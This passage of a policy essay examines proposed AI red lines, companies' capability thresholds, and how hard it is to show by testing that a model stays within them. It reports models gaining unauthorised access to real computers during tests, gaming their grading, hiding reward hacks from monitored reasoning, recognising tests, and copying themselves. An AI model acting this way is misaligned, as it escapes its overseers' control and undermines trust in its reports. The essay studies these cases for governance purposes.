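The line on nuclear command is the easiest to draw precisely. States' procedures specify who may order a launch, so whether a state has given that authority to a machine is a yes-or-no question. The campaign's example also covers "critical" command decisions, which are harder to define. If software warns a president that missiles will land in six minutes and recommends a response, the president still decides, but not very independently. Negotiators could agree on launch authority and debate the other decisions separately.

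A ban on undisclosed impersonation is also fairly clear, because it depends on whether the system has told the user that it is an AI, though some cases are borderline, such as an email that an AI drafts and a person sends. The greater problem is that violations vary in severity. A program that books a restaurant table without saying it is an AI breaks the rule, and so does one that phones a pensioner in her grandson's voice to ask for money, but only the fraud does severe harm. Some users also want a chatbot to play a human character. A disclosure rule therefore seems a good ordinary law, but it probably needs exceptions, which a red line does not allow.

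By contrast, hardly anyone defends AI help with weapons of mass destruction, but Russell and his co-authors acknowledged that such help is difficult to define, since what counts as effective advice depends on the user's intent and background knowledge. The same answer about growing bacteria could teach a microbiologist nothing, help a student pass an exam, or give a would-be terrorist the one step they were missing.

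The clearer examples of red lines describe a decision or an omission, which either happened or did not. Because abilities come in degrees, a regulator who wants to forbid one has to specify how much help from an AI is too much, for which users, and compared with what those users could already do.

### How companies define a dangerous ability

AI companies have tried to answer those questions in their safety frameworks, which define capability thresholds and the measures required at each one. At the 2024 Seoul summit, companies turned this into a general pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

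Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version 3.4) shows what such a definition involves. One threshold covers systems that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. A higher threshold concerns new kinds of weapon whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19. A model reaches this threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. "Otherwise" means, for example, in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. If the baseline rose with every new model, no single model would seem to add much.

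This is far more precise than "facilitate the development of weapons", but much of its meaning still depends on how "significantly" is interpreted. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly objects that OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical threats could mean that a model enables 0.01% of novices or all of them.

For self-improvement, the companies have gone further and set numerical thresholds. The two highest risk levels in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) are "High" and, above it, "Critical". OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and for a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development. A model is Critical for self-improvement if it can fully automate AI research, and OpenAI accepts either of two signs that it can. One is an AI agent that is better than human research scientists.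 The other is a generation of progress, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to its successor, o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of that fifth, which implies about 20 weeks per generation in 2024. At the Critical level, OpenAI plans the same halt as for critical cyberattack ability.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 had a comparable level called AI R&D-5. Anthropic measured progress in effective training compute, which multiplies the amount of computation by the efficiency of the methods. A model would reach the level if it could make effective compute grow as much in one year as it had in two average years between 2018 and 2024. Anthropic estimated the average growth at 35 times a year. Growth of this kind multiplies, so two years' worth is

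35 × 35 = 1,225,

which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000.

The two companies set different thresholds for the same danger, OpenAI at five times the normal speed of research and Anthropic at twice. If AI tripled the pace of a company's research for years, the company would pass Anthropic's threshold without ever reaching OpenAI's. It might still show OpenAI's other sign, a superhuman research agent, but somebody would have to judge whether an agent qualified.

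*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* (May 2026) objects that OpenAI's line would take effect too late, after about three years' worth of progress. That estimate depends on how long the "several months" in OpenAI's line last. At five times the normal speed, three months yield 15 months of progress and seven months yield 35, which is close to the critique's figure. The critique also says that OpenAI has no working definition of a generational improvement, and that outside evaluators checked GPT-5.5 in every category except self-improvement.

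The critique proposes halting when an independent body judges that a model's time horizon has passed two months. The time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR, is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. This at least gives regulators a scale, but they would still have to specify whether two months means working time, about 350 hours, or calendar time, about 1,460 hours.

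### Four revisions of one threshold

Anthropic's attempts to define dangerous self-improvement give some idea of what Segerie's technical body would face. The company added a threshold for AI research in October 2024, split it into two levels in March 2025, and rewrote it in February 2026 as part of a new version of the policy. In April, according to its version history, Anthropic clarified the new wording because readers had noticed that "doubling the rate of progress" could also mean doubling researchers' productivity, which would not necessarily double progress.

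Anthropic revised the threshold again in July, to address the case where overall AI progress stayed constant or slowed down but would have been far slower without AI tools. It decided that this case would not meet the threshold, because the trend might well continue without accelerating. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Under the July version, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic also treats the threshold as crossed if the rate of progress in AI capabilities doubles, automated research plausibly caused much of the doubling, and further acceleration seems likely. It compares the new rate with the rate it would otherwise expect and with the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI.

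Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a baseline year in which computation and efficiency each grow threefold, for a ninefold increase overall. Doubling that rate fits two years of progress into one, which gives 9 × 9 = 81. The earlier figure was about 1,000 because it applied the same idea to a baseline estimate of 35. Since the baseline is squared, the nearly fourfold difference between the two baselines becomes roughly a fifteenfold difference in the threshold.

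Even the lower of the two levels from 2025, the ability to automate an entry-level AI researcher's work, became hard to apply. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". OpenAI has since announced that it "cannot rule out" that a model has reached the company's Critical level for cyber capabilities.

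Anthropic had an easier task than a treaty body would. It wrote the rule, held all the data about its own research and could settle every ambiguity itself, whereas rival states would dispute the same ambiguities.

Anyone who can update a definition can also relax it. Anthropic's first policy had a threshold for autonomous replication, the first item on the Beijing list of red lines. In October 2024 the company demoted it to a "checkpoint" because it had come to think the ability was less dangerous at the level it originally had in mind. Reaching the checkpoint leads to more testing and faster preparation, but no longer automatically to stricter safeguards. The change may have been reasonable. CeSIA's researchers themselves accept that early lines can be too strict, and think it would probably have been a mistake to ban models at the level of GPT-3, although OpenAI had hesitated to release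 even the weaker GPT-2. A treaty would need some rule about who may loosen a definition, and on what evidence.

### What follows when a company reaches its threshold

A threshold also needs a consequence, and Anthropic has changed the consequence more drastically than the wording of its thresholds. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), recounts that the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic dropped the commitment on 24 February 2026. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

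Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still makes two conditional promises to delay, both for models past the threshold for automated AI research. First, if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close to building such a model, it will delay its own work as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Second, if every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument of this kind, Anthropic will delay until it matches their standard. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances.

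Both promises depend on what Anthropic knows about its rivals' unreleased models, so they may be harder to apply than the threshold itself. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* similarly allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment.

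Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and some now consider such promises worthless from any company. The rewritten policy is also in tension with the Seoul commitments, in which Anthropic and the other signatories agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds and may revise them, so it is difficult to hold any of them to this agreement.

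Anthropic's reasoning, if anything, supports the Call. If competition makes it impossible for one company to keep to a strict line, the line has to bind every company. Anthropic also says that outside parties should probably decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which of those arguments are good enough. It adds that countries should harmonise their standards of evidence.

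### A limit on perplexity

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a signatory of the Call, suggested a measure that involves much less judgement. He argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity and base shared safety standards partly on it.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. If p₁, p₂, …, p<sub>N</sub> are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

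loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p<sub>N</sub>) / N, and perplexity = e<sup>loss</sup>.

A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. Developers measure this after pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict a huge body of text.

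Pachocki published OpenAI's losses and linked them to what the models could do. The two middle columns convert his figures with the formula above.

| Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | Model or ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% | First groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50% | Further transformative abilities, which he expects |

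Under his proposal, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a certain milestone. This is a conditional halt in stages. A week later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called for agreed limits, with safeguards before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

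Perplexity has an advantage over the compute thresholds in most treaty plans because it reflects many efficiency gains that they miss. A METR researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thought it was a much better basis than compute for this reason, though he was unsure it was exactly the right one.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to collaborate, but argued that loss misses much of what makes a model capable. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss, about 0.904, yet score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. The difference comes from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good results. Pachocki himself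 notes that step-by-step reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity.

Kaplan also expects that a cap on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be the more dangerous way to make progress. A cap would be hard to apply because each company measures loss on its own private code, so a loss of 0.76 at OpenAI does not mean the same as 0.76 at Anthropic. A treaty would need a common test text that no company had trained on.

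Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress would continue under such a cap. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, scores on a broad index of capabilities rose 52% as fast at a fixed perplexity as they did for the best such models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If this carries over to the leading companies, which Ivanov is not sure of, a cap would at most about halve the speed of progress. Companies under a cap would put more effort into the later stages of training, so the effect could well be smaller.

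A loss limit would be a poor red line by the World Economic Forum criteria. Loss is measurable, but nobody finds a loss of 0.70 abhorrent in itself, and the same number does not yet mean the same thing at different companies. A loss limit would work better as an early warning to help regulators choose which models to examine.

### Who decides the doubtful cases

Experts seem to favour that kind of supporting role for simple numbers. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked specialists from government, business, universities and civil society in autumn 2024 to rate 98 statements from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). Of the 379 people they invited, 166 took part, and not all answered every question.

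Participants agreed that training compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable (1.20), and agreed less strongly with using it to select systems for closer scrutiny (0.68). The survey defined red lines as abilities that are unacceptable whatever safeguards a company adds. Participants agreed that a company should pause development and deployment of a system that crosses one (1.27). Support for a pause was weaker for ordinary capability thresholds, where a company can still respond with better safeguards, even when the company had failed to provide them (0.83).

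| Statement | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics and others should set them | 1.08 |
| Thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers | 0.62 |
| Governments alone should set them | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set them | −1.43 |

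The sample was not representative, and Schuett and colleagues warn that their questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable. Private-sector respondents were also less supportive than the others of having companies notify an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold (0.50 against 1.33).

Still, the participants cared much more about outside verification than about numbers. Nearly a third were neutral on whether thresholds should be quantitative, the largest neutral share for any statement. Their view is reasonable, because laws can often be enforced without numerical thresholds. Courts can convict people of dangerous driving without a statute that lists every dangerous manoeuvre, because a judge or jury has the authority to decide doubtful cases. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision on whether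 a risk assessment is adequate. A red line on weapons advice or self-improvement could probably be enforced despite some vague wording if an independent body made that decision instead.

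## How much evidence would show that a system stays within a line?

An independent body with the final say would still need evidence to decide. Under a duty of affirmative demonstration, the developer has to support the claim that the system will never cross a given line. That claim applies to every situation the system could meet, including those nobody has tested.

A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can receive 100,000<sup>100</sup>, or 10<sup>500</sup>, different prompts of 100 tokens. Most are gibberish, but the sensible ones still far outnumber those a company could test. Since a single forbidden answer to an untested prompt would disprove the claim that a system never crosses a line, no number of acceptable answers can prove it. Testing can at best support the weaker claim that breaches are rarer than some stated rate.

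### The rule of three

Statisticians have a simple formula for that rate. Suppose a system crosses a line with probability p in each trial, and that the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the chances in the next. The chance of n clean trials in a row is then (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. If p were large, a long clean run would be a remarkable piece of luck. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would have given the clean run less than a 5% chance. The largest value they cannot rule out satisfies

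(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, or n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, n trials without a breach give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the breach rate. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, a developer needs 30,000 clean trials. A single breach raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the developer would then need roughly 47,000 trials in total, with no second breach. The 95% describes how often the method gives a correct bound, not the probability that this particular system is below the bound. That probability also depends on what people had reason to believe before the test.

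| Breach rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Breaches at that rate with a million uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10,000 a day |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 100 a day |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 1 a day |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | About 1 every three years |

At a million uses a day, a breach rate of 1 in 10,000 means 100 breaches a day. Stricter targets soon become expensive to test. A company can run 30,000 short chatbot prompts quite cheaply, but if each trial is a long task for an AI agent and costs $10, then 30,000 trials cost $300,000 and 3 billion cost $30 billion.

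Even one breach every three years violates a rule that holds under any circumstances. That rate might be tolerable for defamation, but one system that copies itself beyond anyone's reach may be impossible to recall, so a low average rate is little reassurance about self-replication.

### How aircraft and reactors meet their targets

The last row of the table is the standard for aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration wants failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. To show this by test flights alone, a manufacturer would need 3 billion flight hours without such a failure, which would take 1,000 aircraft flying day and night about 340 years. Similarly, 100 reactors would have to run for 300 years without core damage to show that they meet the American goal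 of less than one case in 10,000 reactor-years.

Neither industry relies on this kind of test. Engineers calculate the rate for the whole machine from the rates for its parts. Imagine an aircraft with three control channels, any one of which is enough to land it, and suppose each channel fails once in 1,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three happen in the same hour is

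0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000000001,

or one in a billion. Each channel needs only 3,000 clean hours of testing.

This result depends almost entirely on the channels failing independently. If 1 in 100 of a channel's failures has a cause that also disables the other two, such as a fire in a shared compartment, the aircraft loses all three channels about once in 100,000 hours, which is 10,000 times the target rate. Safety engineers therefore work hard to find causes that could disable several parts at once.

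AI developers also combine safeguards. A company might train its model to refuse dangerous requests, filter the prompts, filter the answers and ban suspicious accounts. If each of these four layers independently missed 1 dangerous request in 100, only 1 in 100 million would get past them all. But a request disguised as a safety officer's question could get past every layer for the same reason. And no one can divide the model itself into parts with known failure rates.

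*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes a workshop that included people from the nuclear and aviation industries. Participants named two other obstacles: frontier systems are new and constantly changing, so there is little data on past incidents, and they are general-purpose, so it is hard to estimate all the risks they could pose. Some objected that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss numerical targets for it. This is a good argument for setting a target early, but it doesn't help a developer show that a model meets the target, because AI developers have no method comparable to the valve-by-valve analysis that nuclear engineers could do on a plant.

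### Why clean trials can mislead

Like the aircraft calculation, the rule of three assumes independence, and the trials in an AI evaluation are rarely independent. A company might write 300 scenarios and generate 100 variants of each, for 30,000 trials. If the model treats all variants of a scenario alike, the company has only 300 independent trials, and the bound is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000. Weaker correlation also loosens the bound. If the correlation between variants is only 0.1, the usual statistical correction divides the number of trials by 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9, which leaves about 2,750 effective trials and a bound of roughly 1 in 900.

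Actual breaches do cluster. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The resulting rate, about 1 in 120 million, is less reassuring than it looks. All four incidents happened in tests built by the same partner, where a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the open internet, and the first stage of the search flagged only 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access.

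Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%) of a security challenge set by Britain's AI Security Institute with internet access switched on. The two rates differ by a factor of about 25 million. They come from different models and count somewhat different things, but most of the gap probably reflects how often each model had a real chance to do harm. A regulator who receives a breach rate should therefore ask how many of the trials offered such a chance.

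Deployment also differs from testing because users choose their prompts deliberately. If a jailbreak would turn up once in a million randomly chosen test prompts, a run of 30,000 trials would miss it 97% of the time. Once someone posts it online, everyone who wants the forbidden answer can use it, and the breach rate for those users may be close to 100%. The average breach rate over test prompts is then almost useless for estimating the risk.

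A model's abilities can also grow after the test without further training, because users find better prompts and connect it to new tools. Developers try to allow for this through elicitation, which means bringing out as much of a model's ability as they can before measuring it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), on the company's newest model, covers elicitation as part of its risk assessment. But elicitation cannot help with an ability that nobody has thought to measure. Cheng points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) that Google's earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when the model was released, because the benchmark for it did not exist yet.

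The most awkward problem is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. If a model recognised every test, a regulator could learn nothing about its ordinary use, even from a clean record over 3 billion trials. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Google's report covers both test recognition and deliberate underperformance in its chapter on chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

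A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. In the four incidents that Anthropic investigated, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the computers it broke into were real. A model that makes this mistake may be less careful, so training it to suspect tests everywhere would be a poor remedy.

### Good behaviour and written reasoning

Developers can offer four main kinds of evidence that a system will stay within a line: it has behaved well, its safeguards have held under attack, it lacks the ability to cross the line, or somebody has proved mathematically that it cannot. Good behaviour is the weakest of these, at least for systems that might deceive their testers.

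The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist kept wondering, while reading Anthropic's safety report for Claude Opus 4, whether a deceptive model would have produced the same observations (*nostalgebraist's shortform*). The writer strongly doubted that the model was dangerous, but very little of that doubt came from the evidence in the report.

A test result is evidence of safety only if a safe model is more likely to produce it than a dangerous one. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is deceptive, that a safe model would pass a behaviour test 99% of the time, and that a deceptive one would pass 95% of the time because it knows what the testers want. A pass then lowers the chance of deception from 5% to 4.8%. If a deceptive model would pass only 10% of the time, a pass would lower it to about 0.5%. The test's value therefore depends on how likely a deceptive model is to fail it, which developers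 seldom know. They can estimate this by deliberately training a deceptive model and checking whether their tests catch it, though a model that became deceptive on its own might hide it better.

Google tested Gemini 4 Argon in situations designed to encourage it to sabotage safety monitoring, and it did not. In rare cases during training, however, it tried to game its grading. A regulator would have to decide how far the test results make up for that conduct.

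Many current models write out intermediate reasoning steps before they answer, and a person or another AI can monitor these steps for signs of bad intent. This could expose a model that behaves well only because it has noticed a test. But the evidence is only as reliable as the connection between what a model writes and what it does, and training can weaken that connection.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how this happened at Google. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. A shortcut, or reward hack, is a way to earn a good grade without doing the task properly, such as rigging the check the work has to pass. The share of shortcuts the model left unmentioned in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

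The passage Cheng quotes from Google's full safety report also reports that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving when it was probably getting worse. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The original run was small and was not part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger runs.

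Clean reasoning transcripts are therefore not enough for an affirmative demonstration. The developer also has to show how it trained the model, and in particular that it did not reward clean-looking reasoning. Google itself cites the result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Anthropic has this problem too. Its August report discusses reasoning exposed to grading pressure, which Mowshowitz says in *Anthropic Risk Report* happened "quite a lot".

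A developer that knows what share of breaches its monitor misses can adjust the rule of three to account for them. If the monitor misses 11.2%, the developer needs 30,000 / 0.888, or about 33,800, apparently clean trials to show a breach rate below 1 in 10,000. If it misses 36.4%, the developer needs about 47,200. Running that many trials is feasible, but the adjustment assumes that the monitor's miss rate stays the same from training to deployment. In Google's run, the miss rate more than tripled during training.

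### Safeguards that hold under attack

Evidence about safeguards is better in one respect, because the testers are trying to make the system fail. Developers hire red teams to attack a system and find its weaknesses, and give them time to look for jailbreaks. The result does not depend on whether the model itself would refuse, since a filter that blocks instructions for making nerve agents works just as well on a model that would otherwise provide them.

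The rule of three applies here too, with hours of attack in place of trials. If expert attackers spend 2,000 hours on a system and never break it, the upper bound is 3 breaks per 2,000 hours, or about one every 670 hours. That result is still compatible with 15 breaks if 10,000 equally skilled members of the public each spend an hour on the system after its release. Most of the public are less skilled, but they share what they find and can keep trying for years.

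This evidence applies only while the safeguards are in place. Anyone who downloads an open model can remove its filters. Developers and outside testers also switch off safeguards to measure what the underlying model can do, as they did in the British test of Mythos 5. A regulator can therefore learn little from a product's clean record about the same model inside the company's laboratory.

Developers can keep gathering evidence after release. Russell and his World Economic Forum co-authors want continuous monitoring, automatic shut-down when a monitor detects a violation, and built-in safeguards in case the safety argument is wrong. This works for harms that build up gradually or take several steps, but it comes too late if the first violation is catastrophic or if a user needed only one answer to cause harm.

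### Lack of ability, and METR's verdict on Anthropic

A system that cannot do something will not do it, whatever its goals and whoever is using it, so lack of ability is stronger evidence than either good behaviour or safeguards. It is also easier to establish when the system falls far short of the line. If a model fails at the simple steps of making a pathogen even with expert help, better prompts are unlikely to get it through the hard ones. Google used evidence of this general kind for Gemini 4 Argon. It found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although some components of the work were being automated, with people still involved.

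But the margin shrinks as models get stronger, so a company that relies on its model's weakness has to make its argument again for each one, and eventually the argument fails. The company also has to rule out that the model is hiding what it can do.

Companies put such evidence together in a safety case. A safety case covers a stated use, so it suits a braking system better than a chatbot, which people use for almost anything.

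Anthropic's August report is an example of such an argument for frontier AI. It makes eight main claims about misalignment, which means that a model's goals or conduct diverge from what its developers intend. Three of these are that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment the company is unaware of is very unlikely, and that if such misalignment does exist, catastrophic harm from it is somewhat likely to be mitigated.

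A much simplified version shows how claims like these combine. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of strong covert capabilities is 10%, of hidden misalignment 5%, and of mitigation failing 40%. If catastrophe requires all three and they are independent, the risk is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.002, or 1 in 500. But a model with strong covert capabilities would also be better at hiding its misalignment and getting round the mitigations. The three chances would rise together, as in the aircraft with the fire, and the real risk could be much higher than 1 in 500.

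In October 2026 METR published an outside review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

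The review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The reviewers believed the conclusion but found the argument for it inadequate. Anthropic could carry on under the breach reading of a red line, but it would probably fail a strict duty of affirmative demonstration, because that duty concerns the quality of the argument. If the methods would not reveal a higher risk, their reassuring result has the defect nostalgebraist complained of.

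METR had made a similar criticism before. In its February report, Anthropic concluded that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research was very low, but METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this. With much better access in the autumn, METR agreed that the corresponding risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

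Anthropic's wording has become less reassuring as its models have improved. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) put the risk from misaligned autonomous actions at "very low, but not fully negligible" for the models of summer 2025. A year later the company called the risk from misalignment low. The difference is small and the two reports do not assess exactly the same thing, but we would expect the change if much of the safety comes from what models cannot yet do.

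The AI risk researcher Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks talk of auditing such arguments is premature. She says that no settled methods exist for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could clearly verify or falsify. It is also hard to tell whether training has taught models to game the benchmarks for good behaviour. If she is right, a regulator who introduced a duty to demonstrate safety now would first have to define what counts as a passing demonstration.

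### Mathematical proof

Only a formal proof can show that a system will never cross a line. Russell and his World Economic Forum co-authors call formal proof the "gold standard" for establishing properties of software. A proof covers every input, including those that no tester would think of, so it doesn't require independent trials or a guess about what users will do. But it covers only what has been defined exactly, and it holds only if its assumptions are true.

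For some red lines, a useful guarantee is conceivable because it would concern the equipment around the AI and not the model itself.

| Red line | What engineers might prove | What the proof would have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear launch | No launch signal leaves the system unless a person operates a switch | The hardware matches the design, and nobody can bypass the switch |
| Undisclosed impersonation | The software attaches an AI label to every message it sends | Nobody removes the label or copies the text elsewhere |
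| Self-replication | The model's files cannot leave a closed computer system without approval | The hardware has no exploitable flaws, and no employee leaks or approves a copy by mistake |
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | Only narrow properties, such as never printing an item on a fixed list | The list is complete, and no paraphrase or altered version would help |

The nuclear case is the most promising because the circuit that connects a switch to a launch signal can be simple enough to analyse completely, even if the AI advising the person at the switch is complicated. But a proof that no launch signal is sent unless a person uses the switch would still hold if that person always followed the AI's recommendation.

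Showing that a system won't replicate itself is harder. Engineers have proved security properties of small operating-system kernels, the core programs that control access to a computer's memory and files, so a proof about a closed system is plausible. But a useful AI agent needs to send emails, write software and use the internet, and each of these channels either falls outside the proof or needs its own. Such a proof isn't possible for an open model, because the model isn't confined to a closed system.

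Nobody knows how to state a theorem that would rule out weapons advice. "The model never helps anyone make a pathogen" would need an exact definition of help, which better tools for finding proofs would not supply. A regulator could demand proof that a filter blocks a list of known dangerous DNA sequences, but a user might ask for a slightly altered sequence or for the laboratory technique instead. For this red line, developers would have to rely on their model's lack of ability for as long as it lasts, and then on safeguards that people will keep trying to break.

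## Have AI systems already crossed any of the proposed lines?

AI systems have already crossed several of the campaign's ten example red lines. The verdicts below are based on comparing the wording in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* FAQ with the public evidence up to early December 2026. "Undecidable" means the verdict depends on how one reads the wording.

| Example | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
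| Nuclear command and control | Apparently not crossed | No state has announced that it lets AI decide on a launch |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | Undecidable | "Meaningful human control" has no agreed definition |
| Mass surveillance | Crossed | People already use AI for it |
| Human impersonation | Crossed | People already use AI for it |
| Children's safety | Crossed | Offenders already generate abuse material with AI |
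| Superhuman persuasion | Not shown to be crossed | The line has two conditions, and nobody has shown that both hold |
| Malicious cyber use | Undecidable | The ability exists, but "uncontrolled release" is undefined |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Undecidable | Models help novices with some steps, and "facilitate" has no stated minimum |
| Autonomous self-replication | Crossed in laboratories | Models have copied themselves onto weakly defended computers |
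| Termination principle | Undecidable | OpenAI could stop its runaway agents, but only after it noticed them |

### The six lines on use

Habryka's remark that people already use AI for mass surveillance and to impersonate humans is hard to dispute, and offenders use image generators to make child sexual abuse material. Some cases are borderline, such as a city that scans every face in its stations to find one missing child, but whether these three lines have been crossed doesn't depend on them. All 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation against AI mass surveillance in 2021, so a government that practises it today has probably already endorsed a ban.

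The line on nuclear command appears not to have been crossed, though outsiders could hardly check. Autonomous weapons are harder to judge. If software selects a target and an operator has five seconds to cancel the strike, people disagree about whether that is meaningful human control, and armed forces seldom publish how long their operators had. According to the FAQ, Anthropic refused in early 2026 to remove restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War. The dispute suggests that the department wanted to be free to use AI for these purposes, but it doesn't show that anyone had used a fully autonomous weapon.

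The persuasion line applies only to systems that "demonstrably exceed human expert levels" and are used to manipulate large populations. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how much conversations with a model change people's political views. It reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that larger models were more persuasive, and that training a model specifically to persuade had a greater effect than making it bigger. AISI had not seen this lead to more belief in misinformation outside the experiments. None of these results shows that a model is more persuasive than human experts, and the word "demonstrably" means that whoever alleges a breach must prove it.

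### Self-replication

Researchers first announced in December 2024 that AI had crossed the line on self-replication. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University in Shanghai tested two models that anyone can download, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion. They gave each model software that let it type commands into a computer, and told it to make a running copy of itself on the same device. A trial succeeded only if a separate, working copy was running at the end and nobody had helped.

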